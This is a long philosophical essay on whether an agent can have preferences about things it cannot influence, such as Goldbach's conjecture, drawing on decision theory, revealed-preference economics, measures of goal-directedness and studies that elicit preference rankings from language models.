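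A person's choices can reveal preferences only about things the choices affect, and even then the evidence can be mixed. In a later paper, Drèze describes a sailor who is about to cross from Bermuda to the Azores as a storm builds. He can take on a volunteer crew, which would make a storm less likely to break his mast. Nothing he does affects whether the storm crosses his route, so by the invariance proof his decision cannot show how much he minds a storm as such. It is better evidence of how much he minds losing the mast. But he may also enjoy or dislike company, and Drèze notes that the value of an action in itself can be hard to separate from the values of the states. Baccelli (2019) argues that influence over events is not always enough to reveal an agent's beliefs.

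According to Dreze and Rustichini, in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, choices do not identify an agent's probabilities when the agent cannot influence the state. They suggest using hypothetical preferences in such cases. Vera cannot influence the storm on the distant planet, but somebody else could. Nobody can influence G, so only the hypothetical comparison remains.

### Agents that consider the worst case

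All of this assumes that agents maximise expected utility, and some other rules give different results. Under the maxmin rule, an agent that is unsure which credences to have keeps a set of them. It values each act at the lowest expected utility that any of those credences gives.

Suppose that Vera and Felix follow this rule and are so unsure about G that they keep every credence from 0 to 1. They then value each act by its utility in the worse of the two cases. They each have 100 dollars, and their utility is their wealth, plus 300 for Vera if G is true and plus 300 for Felix if it is false. Without a bet, the worst case for each is a utility of 100. If Vera makes an even bet of 50 dollars against G, her utility is 350 if G is true and 150 if it is false, so her worst case improves to 150 and she accepts. The same bet would leave Felix with 50 if G is true, so he refuses it, but he would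 accept the same size bet on G. If they maximised expected utility with a credence of 0.5, both would be indifferent to either bet.

Neither of them influences G, but the maxmin rule assesses each act with the credence least favourable to it, so G no longer adds the same amount to every act and the proof fails. Baccelli uses this rule to argue, against Drèze and others, that bets can sometimes reveal beliefs even when the agent has no influence. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, calls the failure of identification under expected utility a "knife-edge case". In his example, a person who follows the maxmin rule buys full health insurance, and this choice reveals that they value being injured with the payout exactly as much as being healthy without it. So the same preference about G can be inert in an agent that maximises expected utility and only dormant in one that follows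 the maxmin rule.

This distinction helps with an argument about the past in Dougherty (2011), *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*. A patient wakes on Wednesday with amnesia. Either he had four hours of surgery on Tuesday and will have one more on Thursday, or he has had none yet and will have three hours on Thursday. Like most people, he prefers the first schedule, where most of his pain is over. He cannot affect which schedule he is on, but he can take a pill that adds 30 minutes of pain on Thursday if he is on the first schedule and removes 30 minutes if he is on the second. Dougherty argues that a risk-averse patient will take it because it narrows the gap between the good outcome and the bad one.

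On Monday, when all the pain was still in the future, the first schedule was worse because it involved five hours of pain in total and the second involved three. The patient would therefore have accepted a pill that removed 29 minutes from the first schedule and added 31 to the second. If he takes both pills, he has one extra minute of pain whichever schedule he is on, and gains nothing.

Whether taking Wednesday's pill reveals a preference about the past depends on what risk aversion is. A patient who maximises expected utility and finds a third hour of pain worse than a first will take the pill. So will a patient who has the same attitude to future pain but would hate to learn that he had suffered on Tuesday. The choice then shows on which schedule the patient would find extra pain worse, not which schedule he hopes he is on. But *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* defines strong risk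 aversion as a preference to accept some loss to make the worst outcome less bad. If a patient is risk-averse in this sense, his choice depends on which outcome is worst, and so on how he ranks the two schedules.

An observer still has to know which rule the agent follows. Mononen also considers a wider family of rules in which the agent adds a number to an act's expected utility under each credence before taking the lowest result. The number is larger for credences the agent takes less seriously. These numbers can offset a preference about the state. If Felix's number rises steadily from 0 at a credence of 0 in G to 600 at a credence of 1, he values every bet exactly 300 higher than Vera does, and he bets against G just as she does.

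## When an agent's choices are connected with mathematical facts

The invariance proof assumed that Vera's credence in G is the same whichever act she considers. This seems safe, since nobody can make G true. But decision theorists disagree about how an agent should imagine doing something, and on some views an act can go with a change in credence even when it causes nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare three theories that share one formula:

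EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of o, and P(a ↪ o) is the probability of o in an imagined situation where the agent does a. The theories differ in how the agent constructs that situation.

In causal decision theory, the agent imagines changing her act, works out the effects and holds everything else fixed. In evidential decision theory, she treats her act as evidence and asks how probable each outcome is given that she performs it. In functional decision theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, she treats her choice as the output of a computation and imagines that output being different everywhere the same computation runs.

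In Newcomb's problem, evidential and functional agents choose differently from causal agents. An agent can take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. The evidential agent takes only the closed box, because that choice is evidence that the money is there. The expected payoff is $990,000 for taking the closed box alone and $11,000 for taking both. The causal agent takes both, because the choice cannot change what is already in the closed box. The functional agent takes only the closed box, because the predictor has in effect run the same computation that the agent is running now.

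The truth of G, like the contents of the closed box, is already settled when Vera makes any choice. If Vera is a causal agent, her credence in G stays at 0.99 in every situation she imagines, because no act causes G to be true or false. The invariance proof therefore applies.

The causal method gives an odd result if Vera imagines publishing a correct refutation of G. If she holds her credence in G fixed, she is imagining a situation in which G is probably true and a correct refutation of it is in print. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar complaint about Newcomb's problem, where a causal agent who faces a perfect predictor imagines the predictor making a mistake just this once. In the case of G, Vera can easily avoid the problem by describing her act as sending a manuscript to a journal, which she could do whether or not its argument was correct.

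### Publishing a refutation

An evidential agent must consider what sending the manuscript would indicate. Suppose again that G's truth is worth 1,000 to Vera and its falsity is worth 1,000 to Felix. Both have a credence of 0.99 in G, but only 0.1 given that they publish a refutation. The second credence is above zero because long arguments often contain mistakes.

| | Credence in G | Value to Vera | Value to Felix |
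|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a refutation | 0.1 | 100 | 900 |
| Does not publish one | 0.99 | 990 | 10 |

On these figures, Vera would give up as much as 890 units of anything else she values, such as money or reputation, to avoid publishing, and Felix would give up as much to publish. (The 0.99 is an average over both acts, so the credence given that they do not publish must be slightly higher, which can add at most 10 units to the 890.) So a preference about G that has no effect on a causal agent seems to have a very large effect on an evidential one.

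However, the figures don't account for Vera having already read the manuscript when she decides whether to publish it. Publishing a refutation is bad news about G only because people rarely publish one without having found an argument that looks convincing. The standard rule for learning, which Hájek and Pettit state as part of Jeffrey's theory, is that after learning E, an agent's new credence in any statement should equal her old credence in it given E. If Vera's credence in G given such a manuscript was 0.1, it is now 0.1 whether she publishes or not. G then contributes 100 to the expected utility of each act, and the difference of 890 disappears. Finding the manuscript lowered her expected utility by 890 units, and she cannot reverse that by withholding it.

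Yudkowsky and Soares's version of evidential decision theory gives this answer directly, because it evaluates each act given everything the agent has observed. A smaller gap could still remain, because Vera might have a vague sense of whether the argument is sound that influences her decision without her noticing. Her credence in G, given the manuscript, might then be 0.08 if she publishes and 0.15 if she does not, and she would give up as much as 70 units to keep the manuscript to herself.

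The philosopher Ellery Eells answered a similar problem, known as the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for smoking. A simple evidential agent refuses to smoke, since smoking would be a sign of the lesion. According to Eells's "tickle defence", an agent who notices her own craving already has this evidence of the lesion, and smoking gives her no more. Likewise, if Vera notices her vague sense about the argument, her credence moves to 0.08 or 0.15 before she chooses and stays there whatever she does. This defence works only for an agent who can tell what is influencing her. An evidential agent who is unaware of her motives could still act on a preference about G, though she would be wasting her money.

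### Looking for counterexamples

If Vera sends off the manuscript, experts will check it and she will probably find out whether it is right. She might seem to have a reason to avoid hearing their verdict, or to avoid looking for counterexamples.

But a search that is certain to settle G leaves her expected utility unchanged on average, as in the earlier example, and so does one that might settle nothing. Suppose that her credence in G is 0.98 and that she can run a search with a 1% chance of finding a counterexample. If it finds one, her credence falls to 0. If it does not, her credence rises to 0.98 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.9899. Before the search, the average of these two possible credences is

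0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 0.9899 = 0.98

which is where she started. The truth of G contributes 980 to her expected utility whether or not she plans to search. For Felix the falsity of G contributes 20. He has a 1% chance of that becoming 1,000 and a 99% chance of it falling to about 10.1, which also averages 20.

The numbers in the example don't matter. For any possible evidence E,

P(G) = P(E) × P(G | E) + P(not E) × P(G | not E)

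and under the standard rule for learning, the two conditional probabilities on the right are the credences that the agent will have after finding out whether E is true. Some writers call this conservation of expected evidence. An agent cannot expect, on average, that an investigation will move her credence in a particular direction. If she did expect it, she should have moved already.

Vera can't avoid this by choosing investigations that are likely to go well. In 1938, according to Explaining Science (2019), a mathematician showed without a computer that every even number up to 100,000 is the sum of two primes. Suppose Vera had been alive then and thought this work had only one chance in 10,000 of turning up an exception. She could have been almost sure of good news, but it would have raised her credence in G only from 0.98 to about 0.9801. To get a larger rise, she would have had to accept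 a larger risk of a refutation.

All of this assumes that Vera's decision to search is not evidence about G. If she searched only when she had a hunch that she would find something, the tickle defence would be relevant again.

### A letter about G

There is another problem for evidential decision theory that the tickle defence does not solve. Yudkowsky and Soares take it from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), where it concerns a rumour that someone's house has termites. It can be adapted to G. Suppose that somebody has secretly settled G and can also predict Vera's behaviour without error. He is honest but greedy, and he sends Vera a letter asking for 100 units if, and only if, exactly one of these is true:

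- G is true and Vera will pay when she gets the letter.
- G is false and Vera will not pay when she gets the letter.

Vera gets the letter and knows all this. G is certainly true given that she pays and certainly false given that she refuses, so paying is worth 1,000 − 100 = 900 and refusing is worth 0. Vera is an evidential agent, so she pays. How well she knows her own motives makes no difference, because the letter connects her act with G. An agent who did not care about G would keep the 100 units, and so would Felix.

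Paying does Vera no good, as one can see by considering what happens to her in each case.

| | Vera is disposed to pay | Vera is disposed to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| G is true | The letter comes and she loses 100 | No letter comes and she loses nothing |
| G is false | No letter comes and she loses nothing | The letter comes and she loses nothing |

Her disposition affects which letters she gets, but G is the same in both columns. Causal and functional agents both refuse to pay. An evidential Vera who knows that she would pay can expect to lose 0.99 × 100 = 99 units. If she heard about the scheme in advance, she would spend up to 99 units to have her post stopped. Yudkowsky and Soares criticise evidential decision theory for making agents pay to avoid information in cases like this. Conservation of expected evidence still holds, since the letter does not change her average credence in G.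 She avoids the letter because of what she would do after reading it.

An evidential agent could face this situation, though it is unlikely. A preference about G is therefore dormant in an evidential agent and inert in a causal one. Anyone who thinks that paying for the letter is irrational can conclude that the preference should be inert in a rational agent, but that is a claim about which decision theory is correct and does not follow from the fact that nobody can influence G.

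### Choices as outputs of a computation

Functional decision theory raises the possibility that some mathematical facts depend on what an agent chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and a good predictor with two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7,336, the other almost certainly will too, because both compute the same sum. They say that two such systems "subjunctively depend" on the function that both compute. If a decision procedure outputs "take one box" for a certain input, that is a necessary truth, like 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,336.

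*Controlling Constant Programs*, by Nesov, develops this idea for an agent that is itself a computer program. It represents the agent's world as another program, which takes no input and returns a payoff. The agent can settle what the payoff is, even though the world program's code already determines it, just as the definition of pi determines its digits. The agent usually cannot work out the payoff in advance, but it can settle statements about its own output however it likes. Suppose it proves that if it outputs 1, the world program returns 1,000,000, and that if it outputs 2, the world program returns 1,000. It then outputs 1, which settles the mathematical statement that the world program returns 1,000,000.

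Nothing changes at that moment, since the world program was always going to return 1,000,000. In that sense, it is still true that no action can change a mathematical fact. The proposal is that the fact depends on the choice, and that an agent with a preference about the fact should choose accordingly.

Such facts need not seem to be about agents. A theorem completed in 1970 implies that one can translate any statement of the form "this program eventually outputs 1" into the statement that a certain polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. If Vera were a program, some equation would have a solution if she chose tea and none if she chose coffee. A functional agent who wanted that equation to have a solution would have a reason to choose tea.

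Many philosophers would object to this way of thinking about choice. *On Functional Decision Theory* discusses a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. An agent who can see the million dollars gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, but functional decision theory still recommends leaving the $1,000 behind. According to the paper, taking both is rational, even though most people who do so leave with only $1,000 while nearly all who irrationally take one box leave with a million. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a theory of rational choice should be judged by how well agents who follow it do. They also consider the objection that their agents are deluded about controlling abstract functions, and answer that causal agents are no better off, because in a deterministic world a causal agent can really perform only one act and must also imagine acts she will not perform.

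Updateless decision theory is closely related. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent judges policies by the beliefs it had before observing anything, and picks the best one. A policy is a rule for what to do after each possible observation. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of their own theory in which the agent chooses a policy.

An updateless agent would choose a policy of publishing the manuscript. Suppose Vera thinks there is a 1% chance that she will find something that looks like a refutation, and that publishing it would be worth 5 units to her career. If her credence in G is 0.99 under either policy, publishing is worth 990.05 and hiding the manuscript is worth 990, so she chooses to publish. Felix does too, since the same policies are worth 10.05 and 10 to him. The value each of them places on G cancels out, but only because G does not depend on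 which policy they choose.

### Whether G could depend on a choice

G is also equivalent to the claim that a certain program runs forever. The program checks the even numbers greater than 2 in order and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Its code contains only arithmetic and does not refer to any agent's decisions.

That is a good reason to think that G does not depend on anyone's choice, but it does not settle the question. Nesov gives the example of a predictor whose code has nothing visibly in common with the agent's but always produces the same output, so failing to find the agent in the code does not rule out a dependence. Still, nobody has found a connection between an agent's output and G, and the evidence for G comes from checked cases and the distribution of primes, which have nothing to do with what anyone decides. Functional and updateless agents should presumably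 use the same credence in G for every output they consider. If so, the invariance proof covers them too.

Even a slight dependence could change Vera's choice. Suppose she has to choose between acts worth 10 and 7, as before, and the truth of G is worth 1,000. She would choose the act worth 7 if her credence in G were more than 0.003 higher when she imagined choosing that act. Felix would still choose the act worth 10. So it matters which mathematical facts depend on a choice, and there is no agreed way to work this out.

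The difficulty is that a functional agent has to consider logical counterfactuals, which are suppositions about what would be true if some logical or mathematical fact were different. If Vera is a deterministic program that will output "tea", then her outputting "coffee" is as impossible as 6,288 + 1,048 not equaling 7,336. She still has to imagine outputting "coffee" to compare it with "tea".

Logical implication fails to define dependence when the axioms of arithmetic prove what Vera will not do. Under this definition, a fact depends on her choice if it follows from one output and not from another. If the axioms prove that she will not output "coffee", then assuming that she does output it contradicts them. Everything follows from a contradiction, so the axioms prove both that G is true if she outputs "coffee" and that G is false if she does.

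Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, show how this can lead to bad advice. Their procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and recommends the first act for which it finds a proof that the act leads to the outcome. In their example, the acts High, Med and Low lead to payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and the procedure is applied to a simple program that always outputs Low. Since the program provably never outputs Med, there is a proof that if it outputs Med, the payoff is 3. If the procedure considers Med before High, it recommends Med.

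Soares and Fallenstein explain that this error does not arise when an agent applies the procedure to itself. But a preference about G could then cause a different problem. If G is true and the axioms do not prove it, the agent generally cannot prove which outcome any act leads to, because a full description of the outcome includes whether G is true. When the procedure finds no proof, it returns whichever act is first in alphabetical order. A preference about G could therefore stop the agent from choosing sensibly between 10 and 7, even though G has nothing to do with either act. This problem comes from the procedure, which requires a proof of the full outcome, while expected utility requires only a comparison between the acts.

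Implication also doesn't show which fact depends on which, and this brings back the problem of the refutation. Consider a program that searches for exceptions to G up to some limit and publishes any it finds. One can prove that if the program publishes, G is false, and that if it doesn't, there is no exception up to the limit. If this meant that G depended on the output, a program that wanted G to be true would have a reason not to publish an exception. It seems obvious that the program instead publishes because there is an exception. But a functional agent can't find the direction of dependence by asking which came first. In Newcomb's problem, she treats the prediction as depending on the computation that produces her choice, even though the prediction comes before the choice.

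Yudkowsky and Soares consider adding a "true" operator to the theory, which would update an agent's beliefs on the supposition that a given mathematical sentence is true. It could express, for example, the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false. They do not know how to define it. An agent cannot keep every proved theorem at probability 1, because one of those theorems might be about what the agent itself will do.

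They therefore assume that the agent already has a diagram showing which logical facts depend on which others, and they call working out such a diagram from observation "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory. If the diagram leaves G unconnected to Vera's output, her preference about G does not affect her choice. This seems the natural way to draw the diagram, but the theory does not explain what would make it correct.

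People do seem able to reason about some logical impossibilities. Soares and Fallenstein mention the hypothesis that P = NP, which roughly says that any problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If it were true, much of the encryption on the internet would fail, and that claim would still seem reasonable even if someone proved that P and NP are different. People thinking about this case imagine one mathematical fact being different and keep most of the others the same. Imagining Vera's program producing "coffee" likewise means supposing that some step of its arithmetic comes out differently while sums of primes stay the same. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic such a supposition breaks and how far the effects spread, and they are not sure that the question has an answer.

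## Goals as patterns in what an agent does

If Vera is a causal agent who maximises expected utility, her preference about G does not affect her choices, which follow the same pattern as Felix's. Behaviourists hold that to have a goal is to act or choose in a certain pattern, so they would conclude that Vera does not really have this preference. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have each developed versions of behaviourism about goals.

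### Revealed preference

Economists cannot observe preferences directly, but they can observe what people buy. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer behavior on purchases alone. If someone buys tea when they could have bought coffee for the same money, they reveal a preference for tea, and a consistent buyer will not switch to coffee the next time both are affordable. Economists can test predictions like this without any theory of what goes on in the buyer's head.

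Leonard Savage extended the approach to uncertainty in 1954. He took a person to prefer one act to another if they would choose it over the other. He proved that if a person's choices satisfy certain conditions, those choices determine how probable the person thinks each state is and how much they value each consequence. In his theory, an act is any assignment of consequences to states. For Vera's hope to appear in the theory, "G is true" would have to be part of a consequence. She would then need a view about an act that makes G true in every state, including those where G is false. The choice that would reveal her preference is therefore defined mathematically, but nobody could offer it to her.

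*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) discusses a radical version of the approach by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. They hold that economists should test theories only against people's choices, and that two theories that imply the same choices have the same content. On this view, "Vera hopes that G is true" and "Vera hopes that G is false" would describe the same facts, just as 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit describe the same temperature.

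### The intentional stance and a measure of goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett applied a similar idea to anything whose behaviour we want to predict. Someone who assumes that a chess program knows the rules and wants to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen, which hardly anyone could predict from the currents in its circuits. Dennett called predicting behaviour from assumed beliefs and goals the intentional stance, and held that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do.

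MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They start with a utility function that the system might be pursuing. For each level of expected utility that the system could reach, they find the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible in every other way. These policies represent pursuers of the goal at every level of skill. The score depends on how much better the best of them predicts the system's behaviour than random guessing does:

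MEG(π) = max E[ Σ (log π\*(d | x) − log 1/n) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, π\* is one of the policies just described, d is a decision, x is the information the system has when it makes that decision, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and runs towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the mouse wanting cheese is that it will run towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability this prediction assigns to the mouse's actual move is −0.50. For a random guess, the average is −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

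MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is always zero for a utility function that the system cannot affect. If nothing the mouse does affects the utility, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random policy is to toss a coin every time, so the supposed goal predicts no better than guessing. A utility function that depends only on G therefore scores zero for every agent.

This seems to be what the behaviourist needs, but a person usually has other goals as well. Suppose Vera has to choose between acts worth 10 and 7 to her, as before, and picks the better one 80% of the time. The utility function with just these two values scores 0.19. Adding 1,000 if G is true, or if it is false as for Felix, raises the value of every policy by the same amount, so the score doesn't change. The measure therefore supports neither the hypothesis that Vera cares about G nor the hypothesis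 that she doesn't.

One could break the tie by preferring simpler hypotheses. MacDermott and colleagues describe earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others in which an observer starts by giving simpler utility functions higher probabilities, then updates these probabilities on the system's behaviour. Two utility functions that predict the same behaviour keep the same relative odds however long the observer watches. A function that ignores G is simpler than Vera's, so it starts out more probable and stays more probable by the same ratio. Vera's function and Felix's are about equally simple, so the odds between them stay roughly even.

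MacDermott and colleagues describe their score as a measure of evidence, and warn that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness, so an agent that scores zero may still have the goal. They also assume that pursuing a goal means having a particular causal effect on the world, a view they note is common but not universal. Vera does not pursue the truth of G in this sense, but she could agree with that and still hope that G is true.

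Researchers have kept developing such measures. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) cites one by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera and another for large language models. Its title sums up a worry about Dennett's approach, that whether a system has a goal might depend on who is trying to predict it.

### From no prediction to no preference

The behaviourist argument against inert preferences can be set out as follows.

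1. An observer has good reason to ascribe a preference to an agent only if doing so improves predictions of the agent's behaviour.
2. Ascribing an inert preference never improves such predictions.
3. So no observer ever has good reason to ascribe an inert preference.
4. An agent has only those preferences that some observer could have good reason to ascribe to it.
5. So no agent has an inert preference.

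Line 3 alone does not establish line 5, because line 3 is only about what observers have reason to say. Dietrich and List accuse Gul and Pesendorfer of a similar jump. They point out that archaeologists use old pots as evidence for theories about how people lived, not just about pots. Something can also exist even if nobody can observe it. If a shepherd had a dream in the year 1200 and told nobody, he still had the dream, even though no observer will ever have good reason to ascribe it to him.

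A behaviourist can reply that preferences are not like dreams. Dennett compared beliefs and desires to centres of gravity, which physicists use to predict how objects move but which are not extra parts inside the objects. Asking whether Vera has a preference that makes no difference to her behaviour would then be like asking whether a chair has a second centre of gravity that makes no difference to how it falls. On this view, line 4 is part of what we mean by a preference.

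Dietrich and List defend the opposite view, which they call mentalism. On this view, preferences and beliefs are real features of people, just as electrons are real although nobody can see one directly. Their main argument is that scientists normally accept the existence of whatever their best theories require, unless they have an independent reason to doubt those theories. The best theories of economic decisions require preferences and beliefs, so if economics is a normal science, economists should accept that both are real.

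This argument supports the reality of preferences in general, but it does not show that Vera's preference about G is real. Dietrich and List count something as required by a theory only if every acceptable interpretation of the theory includes it. A theory of Vera's choices must include her preference for the act worth 10 over the act worth 7. The theory works equally well whether she hopes that G is true, hopes that it is false or does not care, so it requires none of these attitudes. Dietrich and List also say that the role of preferences is to motivate an agent's actions. They leave open whether this role is what makes something a preference or is only a sign of one. A mentalist who took the first view would have to agree with the behaviourist about Vera.

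In Vera's case, mentalism does give an observer a reason to look for more evidence. Dietrich and List discuss Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who takes the medium-sized apple when there is also a larger and a smaller one, but takes the smallest when the large apple is gone. No ranking of apples by size explains both choices, but politeness does, as do some more complicated preferences. The choices alone do not show which explanation is right. Dietrich and List suggest looking at the guest's choices in new situations or asking the guest. New choices will not help with Vera, so an observer would have to ask her.

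Line 2 also has a weakness. Suppose Vera straightens crooked pictures, plants trees in exact rows and campaigns for regular street grids. An observer who thinks she wants everything to follow a rule without exceptions will predict all of this correctly. G is a rule about numbers, so this theory implies that she hopes G has no exceptions. The theory would be just as accurate if it were restricted to things Vera can affect, but the restriction looks arbitrary and makes the theory more complicated. A preference that improves predictions can therefore have an inert part, and simplicity can be a reason to keep that part.

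This would not help the original Vera, who hopes that G is true for its own sake and has no wider love of order. A behaviourist might also have an equally simple theory that leaves numbers out, for example that Vera likes orderly things around her. But many inert preferences seem to be parts of wider ones. Someone who works to prevent suffering probably also wishes that people in the fourteenth century had suffered less, and it would be odd not to ascribe that wish to them just because it has no effect.

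### Preferences between options that nobody could offer

The philosopher John Broome points out that even ordinary decisions about holidays can involve preferences that no choice could express. His character Maurice would choose Rome over mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. He would choose staying at home over Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would choose mountaineering over staying at home, because he thinks turning it down would be cowardly. His preferences therefore seem circular.

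Maurice can answer that staying at home after refusing Rome is not the same as staying at home after refusing mountaineering, since only the latter is cowardly. His ranking from best to worst is then:

home after refusing Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home after refusing mountaineering

His preferences no longer form a circle. But the ranking implies that he prefers one way of staying at home to the other, and nobody could offer him that choice, because whether he has refused Rome or mountaineering depends on what he was offered. Broome calls a preference practical if the person could face a choice between the two options, and non-practical if they could not.

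In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome uses such cases to criticise what he calls the moderate Humean view, that no single preference is irrational but some combinations are, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Broome objects that if Maurice may always distinguish outcomes in this way, no pattern of choices will ever count as inconsistent. To rule out the distinction, the moderate Humean would have to call Maurice's preference between the two ways of staying at home irrational, but that is a single preference. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* replies that the argument does not defeat moderate Humeanism, because standard decision theory assumes that the description of the options already includes everything relevant to the agent.

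Whoever is right about the Humean, a behaviourist would find it hard to reject all non-practical preferences, because the most natural explanation of Maurice's behaviour includes one. He chooses home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over home. If his preferences are transitive, he must prefer staying home when the alternative is Rome to staying home when the alternative is mountaineering. An observer can therefore work out this preference from his choices. Vera's preference about G is also non-practical, but no such chain of choices leads from G being true to G being false, so her preference is inert and cannot show in what she does.

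### Saying "I hope it's true"

The original Vera never tells anyone about her hope, but suppose a friend asks her. She says she hopes G is true, and Felix says he hopes it is false. They have now behaved differently, so asking seems like a simple way to reveal an inert preference.

But speaking is also an act, and people have reasons for what they say. Suppose an honest answer is worth 2 to both Vera and Felix. G is worth 990 to Vera whatever she says, so saying "I hope it's true" is worth 992 and saying "I hope it's false" is worth 990. For Felix, the first answer is worth 10 and the second is worth 12. The 990 cancels out as usual, so the 2 explains Vera's answer, and she gets the 2 only because she hopes that G is true. Her hope affects what she says by making one answer honest, but she isn't trying to make G true by giving it.

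Whether Vera's preference about G is still inert depends on how one describes her other preferences. If she and Felix both value honesty, they differ only about G and still answer differently, so the preference is not inert. But one could instead say that Vera values saying "I hope it's true" and Felix values saying "I hope it's false". Someone who valued saying the same words as Vera but did not care about G would answer exactly as she does. On that description, the invariance proof applies and the preference about G is inert.

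So Vera's answer is evidence of her hope only if we already assume that she is honest. That assumption is usually reasonable, and we make it whenever people tell us about their headaches. Dietrich and List think that economists should accept people's reports as evidence. They cite John Harsanyi, who in 1955 listed expressions of satisfaction alongside choices as signs of what people value. But we can often check what people say about their preferences. If someone claims to love opera but always turns down free tickets, we soon stop believing them. Nobody can check Vera's answer this way. Her friend obviously hopes that G is true, and that might be why Vera said she does too.

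A behaviourist might count speech as part of the pattern, and hold that Vera hopes G is true because she is disposed to say that she does. This makes honesty puzzling, because an honest answer has to match her hope, and on this view her hope is her disposition to give that answer. Someone who pretended all their life to hope that G was true would then really hope so. It seems better to treat the answer as evidence of the hope rather than as the hope itself, although something other than speech must then make it true that she has the hope.

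### Asking language models what they prefer

Researchers have collected many such answers from language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 models pairs of short descriptions from a list of 500 and asked which "implied state of the world" they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". Some descriptions were about the model itself, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook. Others were about things a model answering a question can't affect, such as an asteroid devastating the Earth or the discovery of a new species in the Amazon. "Goldbach's conjecture is true" could easily be added to such a list, but there seems to be no published result for it.

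Mazeika and colleagues asked most questions ten times, and put the options in both orders. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), choosing the values so that the following formula matched the answers as closely as possible:

P(model prefers x to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's, and both variances are 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose x about 84% of the time. The formula fitted more capable models better. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle like Maurice's. GPT-4o's rankings also stayed similar when the researchers translated the questions into other languages or put them after long stretches of code.

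These results show that a machine can consistently rank things it has no influence over. It is less clear that the rankings are preferences. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It consistently chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They take the repeated "A" as expressing indifference. If a model answered "A" in both orders to a question about G, they would count it as indifferent, but it might instead have no attitude to G.

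Forcing a choice can also make a model appear to have a preference when it has none. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of the answers were neutral. An answer of "A" or "B" to a question about G would therefore be weak evidence of a preference unless the model also had a neutral option.

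Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models rank outcomes consistently as the outcomes get better or worse. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 other statements. A model with stable values should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. Three sizes of GPT-5.4 did this across all seven versions in 25% to 54% of cases without reasoning, and in 58% to 74% with it. The test is strict, since a single small dip counts as a failure. One could similarly test a model that seems to dislike exceptions to G by varying the number of exceptions, from one to a thousand to infinitely many.

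The most direct challenge comes from *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026). The researchers first confirmed that seven newer models ranked outcomes consistently, with rankings that predicted 94% of held-out answers. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake chose the entry written for a highly ranked outcome over one written for a low-ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to do better, since judges chose their entries 77% of the time when the researchers urged them to try hard. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the rankings do not measure desires that motivate the models.

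Nobody could run this experiment with G, because no sponsor can make a conjecture true. The same problem affects studies such as *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), in which 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. Zhou and Ackerman's result still matters for G, because if a model does not try harder for outcomes that it ranks highly and could help bring about, its answer to a question about G is poor evidence that it wants G to be true. The model might have learned from its training text that people who write about G usually seem to hope it is true, and answered as they would.

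The rankings also create a difficulty for the behaviourist argument. If a model's answers count as behaviour, assigning "G is true" a high utility could help an observer predict how the model will compare it with a kayak, an asteroid and hundreds of other things. Ascribing a preference about G would then improve predictions even though the model cannot change whether G is true, and line 2 would fail for preferences that affect nothing except the model's answers. If the answers do not count, line 2 stands, but a model's ranking of asteroids does not show a preference either until someone finds a situation in which the model acts on it.

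## Goals as dispositions to act

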